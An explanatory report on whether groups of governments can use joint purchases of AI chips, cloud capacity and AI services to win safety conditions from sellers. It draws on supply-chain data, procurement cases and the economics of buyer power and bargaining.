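# Coordinated compute purchasing by governments as a lever for AI safety conditions

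## What it means to attach safety conditions to compute purchases

Coordinated compute purchasing means that several governments or firms buy the computing power ("compute") behind artificial intelligence together, or agree on common terms for buying it. Developers use compute to train AI models and then to run them for users. Few companies sell the necessary chips, and governments already spend heavily on them. Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* describes states from the Gulf to Southeast Asia buying compute in the name of "AI sovereignty". A customer of that size could make its order depend on how safely the seller behaves, what the seller discloses, or who gets to use the capacity.

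Safety conditions on compute purchases can matter only because advanced AI needs so much compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Developers paid for this growth because it improved their models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", mathematical relationships that describe how a model's basic error rate falls as its developer adds compute and data. Running the models also takes a lot of compute. Nvidia, which sells most AI chips (processors specialised for AI work, also called accelerators), told its shareholders in 2026 that running models had overtaken training as the main use of its products.

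### One order, from chip design to end user

Suppose CoreWeave, an American company that rents out mainly AI chips (a "neocloud"), orders new servers with Nvidia processors. Nvidia designs those processors but does not make them. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review*, foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung produce the silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the product. TSMC in turn depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print its most advanced chips, and the London think tank Chatham House notes that only the Dutch firm ASML makes them.

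Nvidia has to reserve all this in advance. When demand grows, it may place non-cancellable orders with its suppliers, pay them premiums or put down deposits, according to the business section of the same annual report. It also doesn't always sell directly to the company that will use the chips. Its direct customers include server makers and distributors, so CoreWeave's contract may well be with one of them.

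The servers then go into a data centre, which can be very large. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025. By December it was running an estimated 100,000 of them, with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity.

CoreWeave rents out such capacity. In March 2025 OpenAI, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models), committed to pay CoreWeave up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030, according to CoreWeave's filing. OpenAI uses this kind of capacity to train models and serve customers. Many developers bill those customers by the token, a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word, so the charge for even a single chatbot question pays for a small amount of compute further up the supply chain.

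Real chains are often shorter. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the "hyperscalers", buy chips in bulk and rent out capacity on a far larger scale than CoreWeave. Google also designs AI chips and trains its own frontier models, so it occupies several links. The length of the chain matters for safety conditions because a contract binds only the parties who sign it. For example, a ministry that buys a chatbot subscription has no agreement with TSMC, and one that buys servers has none with the developers who will later run models on them. To bind other companies in the chain, the buyer needs a flow-down clause, which obliges its contractor to pass the same duty on to suppliers or customers.

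### What a government can buy, and what it can ask for

*Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, Eyre's paper on purchasing by the United States government, divides the market into hardware, cloud computing, models and finished applications. Models and applications raise much the same issues for a buyer who wants to attach safety conditions, so they can be treated together as AI services, alongside chips and compute time.

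Britain bought chips when it paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The machine contains 5,448 Nvidia GH200 processors, according to the University of Bristol's *Bristol is home to the world's fastest university-based supercomputer*. TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer* puts the cost at £225 million to build and £75 million to run for five years. Under an access condition, which sets aside capacity for named users, the university's own researchers use 5% of the machine, and other researchers and British businesses share the rest. This condition didn't need Nvidia's agreement because it applied to the university as host. A government that owns the hardware can set such conditions without the chipmaker, but it has to build and run a machine.

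Buying compute time means paying to use someone else's chips. In July 2026 the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the European Union and its partner states buy supercomputers, opened a tender for compute time. It and several of those states will jointly buy access time from "AI gigafactories", very large data centres that consortia will build, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Bidders may include foreign companies, but only if they meet requirements on EU control, security and jurisdiction, according to Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories*. The security requirements are safety conditions in the broad sense that they demand protective measures, but they protect the service from outside interference, not the public from a dangerous model.

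The clearest recent example for AI services comes from California. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, within 120 days, certifications in which companies seeking state business would "attest to and explain" their safeguards (Governor of California, 2026). *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards*, a note from the law firm Wiley, lists the subjects as illegal content, harmful bias in models, and violations of civil rights and liberties. This is mainly a reporting condition, so a vendor with weak safeguards could comply by describing them accurately, unless the state also sets a minimum.

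Conditions aimed at the most severe risks could include safeguards that only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility for. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists several, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities, monitoring use for illicit requests, and giving the government a model to test before release. A buyer of AI services could write any of these into its contract with the developer, but a chip buyer could not get them from Nvidia, which does not control how its customers train or release models. The buyer could at most ask Nvidia to require its customers to adopt them, and Nvidia has many customers besides any one group of governments.

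Conditions also differ in how much of the seller's business they cover. A contract-specific condition applies only to what this buyer receives, such as the monitoring of a model on government servers, while a firm-wide condition applies to everything the seller does, including its sales to others. Contract-specific conditions are much easier to win, but they don't change the rest of the seller's business. Eyre points out that although a condition binds only the company that wins the contract, requiring every bidder to promise compliance may make the practice an industry standard. That seems plausible for paperwork and technical standards. It is less clear for safeguards that slow a product's release, since a developer could use one procedure for government and another for everyone else.

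### Why compute looks like a good point of control

Governments could try to influence AI through data, algorithms or skilled people instead of compute. Sastry and colleagues make the case for compute that later work repeats, though they credit T. Hwang (2018) as among the first to highlight its importance. They base their case on four properties of compute.

Compute is detectable because a large cluster needs thousands of chips, a building the size of several football fields and a power supply to match. An Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy a published one, and the United States government failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the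 RSA encryption method. Compute is quantifiable too. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas there is no good unit for talent. Finally, the supply of compute is concentrated in a handful of companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with that of nuclear technology. The sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

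Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what runs inside it, and that most large data centres hold ordinary servers. They also note that compute is only a proxy for danger, because a small specialised model may do harm and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Ball puts the algorithmic improvement at around 400% a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts the main argument and adds that developers may come to use other types of compute.

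Sastry and colleagues focused mostly on public authority. Their twelve illustrative mechanisms include an international chip registry, mandatory reporting by cloud companies and physical limits on networking between chips, but not purchase contracts. For a buyer, the same four properties have mixed effects. A buyer can count the chips it paid for, which helps. A government that owns chips can exclude others from using them, but one that rents computing time has only the power its contract provides. Concentrated supply helps a regulator, which has fewer companies to watch, but leaves a customer with few alternatives if a seller rejects its terms.

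### Who can refuse, and what refusal costs

Governments attach strings to many things, and the strings differ in how easily the other side can decline them.

| Instrument | Who can refuse | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase condition | The seller | The profit on that sale, less whatever the next customer would bring |
| Subsidy condition | The recipient | The grant or loan; ordinary sales continue |
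| Regulation | Nobody who operates in the territory | Penalties, or leaving the market |
| Export control | Neither the seller nor the foreign buyer | Penalties for the seller; the buyer goes without |

The main difficulty in attaching safety conditions is that the seller may have other customers. If chips are scarce and another company will take the same servers at the same price, the seller loses almost nothing by refusing a government's terms. It loses more if the order is large or it has spare capacity. The buyer may also have a poor outside option, which is the economists' term for what a party gets if a deal fails. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that each year of delay reduces the value of a typical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States by about $550 million, or more than 5%. Their estimate is for a commercial operator and comes from a model with many contestable assumptions,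 but it suggests that holding out for better terms is expensive.

California's executive order shows how purchasing conditions differ from regulation. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026), observes that the order puts safeguards into contracts instead of creating generally applicable legal duties. A company that dislikes the safeguards can stop selling to the state and still sell to Californians. The method appeals to the government because it is fast. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* calls it faster than legislation and harder to unwind than policy. The second claim is debatable because a governor can revoke an executive order, though signed contracts would last longer.

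Purchases and subsidies can be hard to tell apart. In the European tender, the public contribution is a guarantee to buy computing time, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*. This advance commitment makes the public side an anchor customer and allows a facility to find finance. An operator that could not build without the guarantee is in a much weaker position than Nvidia to refuse conditions. The operator still needs chips, though, and the European Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

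Export controls, the rules by which a government licenses or bans sales abroad, leave buyers the least room to negotiate. When the US government required export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge and its Chinese customers had no say. Several writers propose using export controls for safety. Belfield would let only states with certified oversight of frontier AI import advanced chips, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise suggests making exports depend on safety terms. Under both proposals, the country that controls the chips sets terms for buyers, whereas in coordinated purchasing the buyers try to set terms for the supplier.

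### Five claims that must all hold

For a group of buyers to obtain safety through its orders, five separate things have to be true.

1. The group matters to the seller. Its orders, or its promise of future orders, must be worth more to the seller than the condition costs, given who else is waiting to buy.
2. The buyers can check the condition. Otherwise the seller can sign and change nothing. Counting delivered chips is simple, but seeing what a developer does on them is not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) complains that existing policies assume such checks are technically feasible without demonstrating it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* puts the main obstacle elsewhere, in persuading leading AI nations to adopt checks built into chips.
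3. The law allows it. Public buyers have to follow procurement rules, which may limit demands about a supplier's other business. Companies that buy together have competition law to consider.
4. The group stays together. Any member can be tempted to drop the common terms in return for earlier delivery, and the cost of delay makes that a real temptation.
5. The seller's home government does not block it. Most of the important sellers are American, and Washington can restrict what they ship and to whom.

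All five claims must hold, which can be unlikely even if each one is likely. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. In practice they are not independent. For example, adding members makes a group's orders more valuable to the seller but also means more members might defect. A firm-wide condition would do more for safety than a contract-specific one, but it costs the seller more, is harder to check and is more exposed to legal challenge. Bringing in the United States would remove much of the risk under the fifth claim, but it would also give the United States a veto over what the other members can ask for.

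## When a large buyer can win better terms from a powerful seller

A group of governments can win safety conditions only if its orders matter to the seller. Economists have argued about when a buyer's size achieves that since John Kenneth Galbraith's *American Capitalism* (1952) introduced the term "countervailing power" for the power that large buyers gain in response to large sellers. Galbraith wrote about prices and wages, but accepting a costly condition can reduce a seller's profit just as cutting its price can. Dobson, Waterson and Chu (1998), in *The Welfare Consequences of the Exercise of Buyer Power*, a report for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, note that buyers exert power through contract conditions as well as prices.

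### Galbraith's argument and Stigler's objection

Economists before Galbraith expected competitors to keep a seller in check, because a mill owner who overcharged would lose his customers to another mill. Galbraith argued that in industries where a few giant firms avoided undercutting one another, customers now had to provide the check instead. A seller's monopoly profits give its customers a reason to organise, because they can win a share of those profits if they succeed. Strong buyers therefore tend to appear wherever there are strong sellers.

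Galbraith's clearest example, in a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), comes from labour. American steelworkers still worked a twelve-hour day in the early 1920s, and the steel companies' power eventually drove them to form a strong union. Farm labourers mostly formed none, because farmers had no monopoly profits worth pursuing. His main example among buyers of goods was the big retail chain. A chain could make a product itself, or give one supplier all its business in return for a lower price. More often it kept the supplier unsure of its next order. This gave the chain leverage because a manufacturer that had planned production around one customer would lose heavily if that customer left.

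Galbraith also set limits to his theory. "A scarcity of demand is a prerequisite", he wrote, because sellers with plenty of customers don't need to give in to any of them. He gave the example of the American steel and cement industries, which had long used a pricing scheme that protected them from price-cutting. When the courts abolished the scheme in 1948, little changed, because the companies were already straining to meet demand and had no reason to cut prices. By this account, a buyer group would have little power over a chipmaker with a waiting list.

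Many economists disliked the book. The American Economic Association added a special session on it to its annual meeting, and Galbraith remembered someone at lunch saying it was time to hear the speakers "kill off Galbraith". *Countervailing Power* (Snyder 2008), an economics dictionary entry, cites George Stigler's "The Economist Plays with Blocs" (1954) as the criticism of the time. Stigler's main objection was that Galbraith had not explained why a bargain between two powerful parties should eliminate monopoly profits, since the parties might simply divide them.

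Later work has mostly supported Stigler on this point. Dobson and Waterson (1997), in *Countervailing Power and Consumer Prices*, modelled shops that negotiate with a single supplier and found that a merger among the shops lowers consumer prices only if the remaining shops are very close substitutes. Gaudin (2017) found that larger buyers win lower prices from suppliers under a broad range of assumptions, but generally don't pass the savings on. Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, a paper for the American Antitrust Institute, cites some health care studies which found that hospitals charged insurers less where insurers were more concentrated, but patients' premiums still rose. She concludes that countervailing power reliably helps only the parties who exercise it.

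Alexander allows one notable exception, the federal government when it buys on consumers' behalf. A group of governments could claim the same exception because it has no customers to overcharge. But Stigler's objection still applies in another form. A ministry with some bargaining power can use it to get a lower price, earlier delivery, or a data centre on its own territory. Safety conditions compete with all of these, and a firm-wide condition also benefits countries that bought nothing.

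### Bargaining over a surplus

In *The Economics of Buyer Power*, Inderst distinguishes two ways a large buyer can use its size. It can push the market price down by buying less if it faces many small suppliers, but it has to negotiate if it faces a strong one. Buying AI chips or frontier models clearly involves negotiation, which economists usually analyse with a model descended from one John Nash published in 1950.

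Suppose a buyer and a seller are discussing one order. The order is worth V to the buyer and costs the seller C to supply. If the talks fail, the buyer gets b from its best alternative and the seller gets a profit of a from its own. These are their outside options. An agreement creates a net surplus of

S = V − C − a − b

which is what the two can gain together, over and above what they could get apart. If S is negative, there is no deal. If it is positive, the model assumes that they agree on the payment T that makes the following product as large as possible:

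(V − T − b)^β × (T − C − a)^(1 − β)

The first bracket is the buyer's gain from the deal and the second is the seller's. The symbol β is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the buyer's skill, patience and anything else that helps it in the talks. The solution is simple. Each side gets its outside option plus a share of the surplus:

buyer's gain = b + β × S

seller's profit = a + (1 − β) × S

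A buyer therefore does better if it has a good alternative, if the seller has a bad one, or if β is high. Joining a group can help with the first two. It isn't clear that it raises β, and a committee of governments may well negotiate worse than one determined ministry.

Adding a safety condition that is worth w to the buyer and costs the seller k changes the surplus from S to S + w − k, so both sides gain from including it whenever w is greater than k. The payment T rises by β × k + (1 − β) × w. If the condition is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 50, and β is one half, the buyer pays 65 more and the two sides are each 15 better off.

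In the model, a condition that is worth more than it costs goes into the contract however weak the buyer is, and bargaining power only decides who pays for it. This differs from the usual picture, in which a strong buyer forces terms on a reluctant seller. The result assumes that each side knows what the condition costs, that the buyer can check compliance, and that the buyer has money to pay more, and these assumptions often fail in practice. The method also calls for caution. *Market Power in Bilateral Monopoly*, a recent paper on the case of one seller and one buyer, notes in its summary of earlier research that economists often determined the price by assuming a bargaining procedure, such as letting one side name it.

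### When joining together helps, and when it hurts

It seems natural that two buyers should do better together than apart. Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, showed that this depends on the seller. They studied cable television, where a company that makes channels sells them to local cable operators and also earns money from advertisers. Let G(Q) be the supplier's gross surplus, meaning what it earns from reaching Q homes before counting the operators' payments. The supplier bargains with each operator separately, and each operator assumes that all the other deals will go through. An operator with q homes therefore adds G(Q) − G(Q − q) to the supplier's surplus. If each pair splits the gain equally, two operators of that size do better by merging when

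G(Q) − G(Q − 2q) > 2 × [G(Q) − G(Q − q)]

This holds when G is concave, meaning each extra home adds less than the one before, and fails when G is convex, meaning each extra home adds more.

For example, suppose a supplier earns 10 from advertisers with one operator and 16 with two. Each operator adds 6 when it negotiates as the last to sign and gets credit for half of that, so the pair gets credit for 6. If they merge, they add the full 16 and get credit for 8. But if the supplier earns 6 with one operator and 16 with both, each adds 10 as the last to sign. The pair then gets credit for 10, and merging would reduce that to 8. Chipty and Snyder estimated that the function for cable programming was convex, as in the second case, so cable operators would have weakened their position by merging.

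Whether a group of governments can win better terms for compute by buying together depends on the seller. Snyder notes that the surplus function is concave if the supplier's costs rise as it produces more. This fits a chipmaker that has to pay its suppliers extra for rush orders, and a large buyer would have an advantage there. But if other customers are waiting to take the same chips at a single price, the seller loses the same amount on each chip it doesn't sell to the group, however many the group wanted. The surplus function is then a straight line, and size alone gives no advantage. For a new data centre, most of the cost comes before the first sale. A small customer can assume that others will cover that cost, but a customer so large that the project would fail without it has to help cover it.

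A large buyer also has more trouble replacing its supplier. *Buyer power and mutual dependency in a model of negotiations* starts from the standard argument that a seller finds it hard to replace a big customer, but adds that the customer also finds it hard to replace the seller, since rivals would have to expand output at rising cost to serve it. In the paper's model, the buyer's dependence is the stronger effect. This could weaken governments' bargaining position when they buy AI chips together. A university that wants fifty accelerators can switch from Nvidia to a competitor fairly easily, but a group of governments that wants a hundred thousand would first have to find a competitor with that many to sell.

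Experiments also suggest that the seller's circumstances matter more than the buyer's size itself. Normann, Ruffle and Snyder ran laboratory bargaining experiments, and Snyder reports that large buyers got discounts only when the surplus function had a particular curvature, as the theory predicts.

### The evidence from antibiotics

The most useful real-world test for a buyer group comes from Ellison and Snyder (2010). *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* examines whether a buyer's size brings discounts from any seller, or only from sellers that face competition. American drugstores suit this question because the same shops buy from both kinds of seller. While a branded drug is under patent, a pharmacist filling a prescription for it has to buy it from the one company that makes it. Once the patent has expired and several companies make generic copies, the pharmacist can choose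 among them.

Ellison and Snyder used sales records for 132 antibiotics from January 1992 to August 1996 to compare the prices manufacturers charged chains and independents (defined in the data as firms with four or more drugstores and firms with three or fewer). Each comparison covered the same drug from the same manufacturer in the same package and month, so differences in what the shops bought could not distort it. The main comparison used about 107,000 such observations. They then compared hospitals with drugstores in the same way.

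| Supply of the drug | Chains compared with independents | Hospitals compared with drugstores |
|---|---|---|
| One branded maker, no generics | 0.2% more (no real difference) | 8% less |
| Branded drug, generics available | 0.3% less | 33% less |
| Generic, one maker | 1.7% less (weak evidence) | 15% less |
| Generic, several makers | 0.3% less (no real difference) | 15% less |

(These are differences in the logarithm of price, which are close to percentages when small. The 33% is about 28% in ordinary terms.)

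The chains got no discount from a monopolist and only tiny discounts elsewhere. For generics with several makers, where competition is strongest, Ellison and Snyder suggest that competition had already pushed prices close to cost, leaving large buyers nothing to win. Galbraith had made a similar point when he wrote that buyers can take only profits that the supplier has.

The hospitals' discounts were much larger, and Ellison and Snyder attribute them to the hospitals' ability to refuse a drug. A hospital can draw up a restrictive formulary, a list of the drugs its doctors may prescribe, and leave off a drug if the manufacturer wants too much money for it. Size is an unlikely explanation, because the largest drugstore chain had more than 6,200 shops and the largest hospital chain had about 170 hospitals. When Ellison and Snyder compared hospitals with chain drugstores alone, the discounts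 hardly changed. Their data left out secret rebates, which probably made the hospitals' true discounts even larger.

The study has limits as a guide to compute. It measures only prices, so it would miss any other favours a manufacturer granted a large customer. Its "chains" ranged from firms with four shops to firms with thousands, which may hide some of the effect of size. Even the largest chain could not turn away a customer with a valid prescription, whereas a government can usually postpone an order, though doing so has drawbacks.

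Still, the same pattern has turned up in other markets. Ellison and Snyder point to a British inquiry into groceries, which found that large supermarkets got significant discounts on store-brand goods, where they could switch suppliers, but not on suppliers' brands. They also cite a study of hospital services in which insurers gained a little from size and more from being able to send patients to cheaper hospitals. Ellison and Snyder conclude that purchasing coalitions may achieve little where sellers don't compete. They had in mind the American states then forming alliances to buy medicines, probably the closest parallel in this literature to governments buying compute together.

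A later paper, *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry* (Doudchenko and Yurukoglu, 2016), estimated that large American television distributors such as Comcast pay about 25% less for content than smaller ones. This is hard to reconcile with Chipty and Snyder's result for much the same industry. The difference may be partly due to method, because Chipty and Snyder inferred bargaining positions from advertising revenue, while Doudchenko and Yurukoglu modelled the negotiations themselves. It may also matter that a distributor carries many channels and can threaten to drop one. If so, the television result agrees with the antibiotics study, because the discount comes from size combined with a believable threat to go without the product.

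*Three views on economic power* (Chirat and Lojkine, 2024) reports a related point that Robert Solow, a leading mainstream economist, made against Galbraith in 1980. Solow said that listening to Galbraith made him think of "the discipline of competition" and of how many substitutes any commodity has. A buyer group could take advantage of substitutes by drawing up its own version of a formulary. It would publish its conditions, list the suppliers that accept them, and buy only from the list. This should work better for AI services, where several developers offer models of similar quality, than for chips, where Nvidia sells most of the supply. Governments would also have to accept that their staff might go without the best model for a while, and hospital managers accept something similar when they leave a drug off the list.

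### A worked example

The following numbers are an invented illustration. A group of governments wants to buy 10 units of compute at a price of 30 each, and each unit costs the seller 10 to make. The most that the seller will bear in conditions before it walks away is

10 × (30 − r)

where r is the price that the next buyer would pay for the same units. If there is no next buyer, r is the cost of 10 that the seller saves by not making the unit. So a seller with spare capacity will bear up to 10 × (30 − 10) = 200. If other customers are queuing to buy at 29, it will bear only 10 × (30 − 29) = 10.

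The group is considering two conditions. Under the contract-specific condition, the seller would monitor how people use the group's units, at a cost of 5 per unit. The firm-wide condition, such as an outside audit of the seller's safety practices, would cost 50 in total, however much the group buys.

| Situation | Most the seller will bear | Contract-specific condition | Firm-wide condition |
|---|---|---|---|
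| Spare capacity, group buys 10 | 200 | Costs 50: seller accepts | Costs 50: seller accepts |
| Spare capacity, one member buys 2 alone | 40 | Costs 10: seller accepts | Costs 50: seller refuses |
| Queue at 29, group buys 10 | 10 | Costs 50: seller refuses | Costs 50: seller refuses |
| Queue at 29, group buys 10 and pays 34 | 50 | Costs 50: seller just accepts | Costs 50: seller just accepts |

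With spare capacity, a buyer of 2 units could get the contract-specific condition without pooling, because the cost of the condition shrinks along with the order. Pooling matters for the firm-wide condition because its cost stays at 50, and a buyer of 2 units could extract only 40. This is a good reason for governments to concentrate joint purchasing on firm-wide conditions and to negotiate simpler, contract-specific terms individually.

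Under a queue, the group has to pay for the condition, whichever of the two it wants. The seller gives up 29 per unit by serving the group, so it needs a price of 34, which is 29 plus 5 for the condition. Pooling still saves money, because a single buyer of 2 units that wanted the firm-wide condition would have to cover the whole 50 and pay 54 per unit. If five countries buy 2 units each, each pays 8 more in total than it would at a price of 30. A country that values the audit at 20 would pay that 8 but would not pay for the audit alone. Each country would do better if the other four paid and it stayed out, so the group would be hard to hold together.

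By getting bigger, the group could in principle avoid paying more for the firm-wide condition, but not for the contract-specific one. Under the contract-specific condition, the seller gains 1 and loses 5 on each unit, however many it sells. Under the firm-wide condition, an order of 50 units at a price of 30 would leave the seller with 50 × 1 = 50, just enough. The group would probably need fewer units, since the seller might not find other customers for all 50 at 29. Snyder describes a model in which large buyers get discounts because the seller can place a large rejected order only with customers who value the extra units less and less.

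Assuming a fixed cost of 50 also makes the firm-wide condition look easier to win than it may be. An audit may cost roughly the same for a seller of any size, but the cost of other safeguards rises with sales. Suppose a condition adds 5 to the cost of every unit, including those that other customers buy. With spare capacity, the seller earns 20 on each of the group's units, so it will agree only if the group buys at least a quarter (5/20) of everything it sells. Few groups of governments could reach that share of a large chipmaker's sales. Under the queue, the margin is only 1, so no share would be large enough.

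The seller would give up as much as 200 only if it were sure that the group would otherwise leave. A group that badly needs the compute can't convincingly threaten to leave, and the seller may guess how badly it needs the compute from how much a delay would hurt it. Any discount the group wins also reduces the conditions it can get. If it bargains the price down to 25, the most it can get in conditions falls from 200 to 150.

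### What an advance commitment adds

So far the seller has known exactly what the next buyer would pay, but in practice it often has to build capacity years before it sells, without knowing whether demand will last. A buyer that commits in advance reduces that uncertainty. Galbraith noticed this among the retail chains, which could give a supplier "security in his volume" in return for a lower price. Snyder explains the effect using the bargaining model. If a supplier dislikes risk, its surplus function is in effect concave even when its costs are not, so large buyers can get better terms.

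In the worked example, suppose the seller expects the market price to be either 40 or 18, with equal probability, when its capacity is ready. The average is 29, as in the queue above. But a seller that has borrowed to build might fail at 18, so it would accept a guaranteed price of 24 instead. If the group commits now to buy 10 units at 30, the seller will accept conditions that cost it up to 10 × (30 − 24) = 60, which is enough for either condition but not both. Without the commitment, the seller would accept only 10, and doubling the order to 20 units would raise that only to 20. In this case, removing the seller's risk is worth far more than extra volume.

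The group takes on the risk that the seller gives up. If the price falls to 18, the governments overpay by 120, and if it rises to 40, they save 100. On average they pay 10 extra for a condition that costs the seller 50. That looks like a good bargain for governments, since they can usually absorb a loss more easily than a young company with debts, though it may not seem like one to them in a year when newspapers report that they overpaid.

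Purchase commitments should therefore have the most influence over companies that must borrow to build, such as neoclouds and the bidders in the European tender. A chipmaker with large cash reserves needs them less, although Nvidia bears some of the same risk because it has placed non-cancellable orders with its own suppliers.

The group has the most influence just before it signs and loses most of it once it has promised to pay, so it has to settle the conditions, and the penalties for breaking them, in the original contract. The obvious penalty is a right to cancel, but that makes the commitment less useful to the seller, because a bank will lend less against an order that the customer can cancel. Dobson and colleagues warn more generally that suppliers may invest less if they expect buyers to act opportunistically later. A group could reduce this problem by fixing a price reduction for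 each breach and keeping cancellation for the most serious ones, so that the bank can work out in advance how much income is at risk.

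## Who sells AI compute and how much governments buy

Sellers of AI compute have very little reason to accept a buyer's conditions unless they have spare capacity, and in late 2026 nearly every important supplier has a queue of customers. Governments also account for a small part of total demand, though they matter more to some sellers than to others.

### Chip design

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, about double the figure a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so it kept about three quarters of each dollar of revenue after paying to make its products.

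Revenue is a poor guide to market share because Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, measures computing power instead. Its *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations the chip can perform per second by the number an Nvidia H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments in the same unit for the last quarter of 2025.

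| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of the five | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | Cloud companies, developers, governments |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% | Google itself |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | Cloud companies, developers, governments |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | Amazon itself |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | Chinese companies |

Epoch AI says most of these estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and it is least sure about the ones for Amazon. The unit is also based on a chip's specifications, which may differ from its performance in use.

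A government has less choice than the table suggests. Google sold its chips to no one else until 2026, when it began selling some to companies such as Anthropic. Amazon rents out its chips through its cloud. A government that wants to own chips and rules out Huawei is left with Nvidia and AMD, and Nvidia shipped 93% of the computing power those two sold. AMD's position has probably improved since then. Anders Storm, who writes an investment newsletter, cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's share would double to about 10% by mid-2026.

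Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand. In August 2026 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, forecast 70% revenue growth for the next fiscal year and said demand would support much more (Gerut 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). By November the company had raised the forecast to about 75% (Kerravala 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Executives have an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but Nvidia has also staked money on it, raising its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

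### Chip making and memory

Nvidia and AMD depend on the same few suppliers. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data at high speed. Epoch AI finds that Taiwan's TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic. TSMC also essentially controls CoWoS, the packaging method that places the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. Epoch AI reports that advanced logic, CoWoS packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023.

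Shortages of packaging and memory are harder to relieve than a shortage of logic. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging (CoWoS) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. A chip designer who needs more logic can try to outbid the makers of phones and laptops, but one who needs more packaging has to take it from another AI chip designer or wait for TSMC to expand. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025.

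By 2026 the most visible shortage was in memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory had already risen from 52% to 63% of AI chip designers' component spending over 2024 and 2025, while that spending grew from about $22 billion to $52 billion a year. Gerut reports that memory costs have since pushed up prices across the technology sector. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told her that Nvidia had probably protected itself by signing long-term, fixed-price agreements with memory suppliers early.

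The shortage weakens any buyer without a very large contract. A memory maker that can sell its output years ahead will favour customers who can commit for years, as Nvidia can. Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala. Gerut reports that its commitments jumped from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026, which the company attributed to rising memory costs. Most governments budget year by year and could not easily sign anything comparable. They get their memory inside finished chips and servers, after Nvidia and its largest customers have settled who receives them first.

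Switching to a competitor also helps less than usual, because AMD needs HBM from the same three companies. In the bargaining model, the shortage worsens the buyer's outside option and improves the seller's. It also raises prices directly. Bill Birmingham, a fund manager quoted by Gerut, wrote that Nvidia had been raising its prices by about 15% to cover memory costs.

### Cloud capacity

A government that can't buy chips can rent them, but the companies it would rent from are also the largest buyers of chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. These figures describe ownership and not the rental market, since the five companies use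 much of the capacity themselves and Meta is not a major cloud seller. Hyperscalers hold a smaller share of total data centre capacity, which Synergy Research Group puts at 48% and projects to reach 67% by 2031, according to longform.social.

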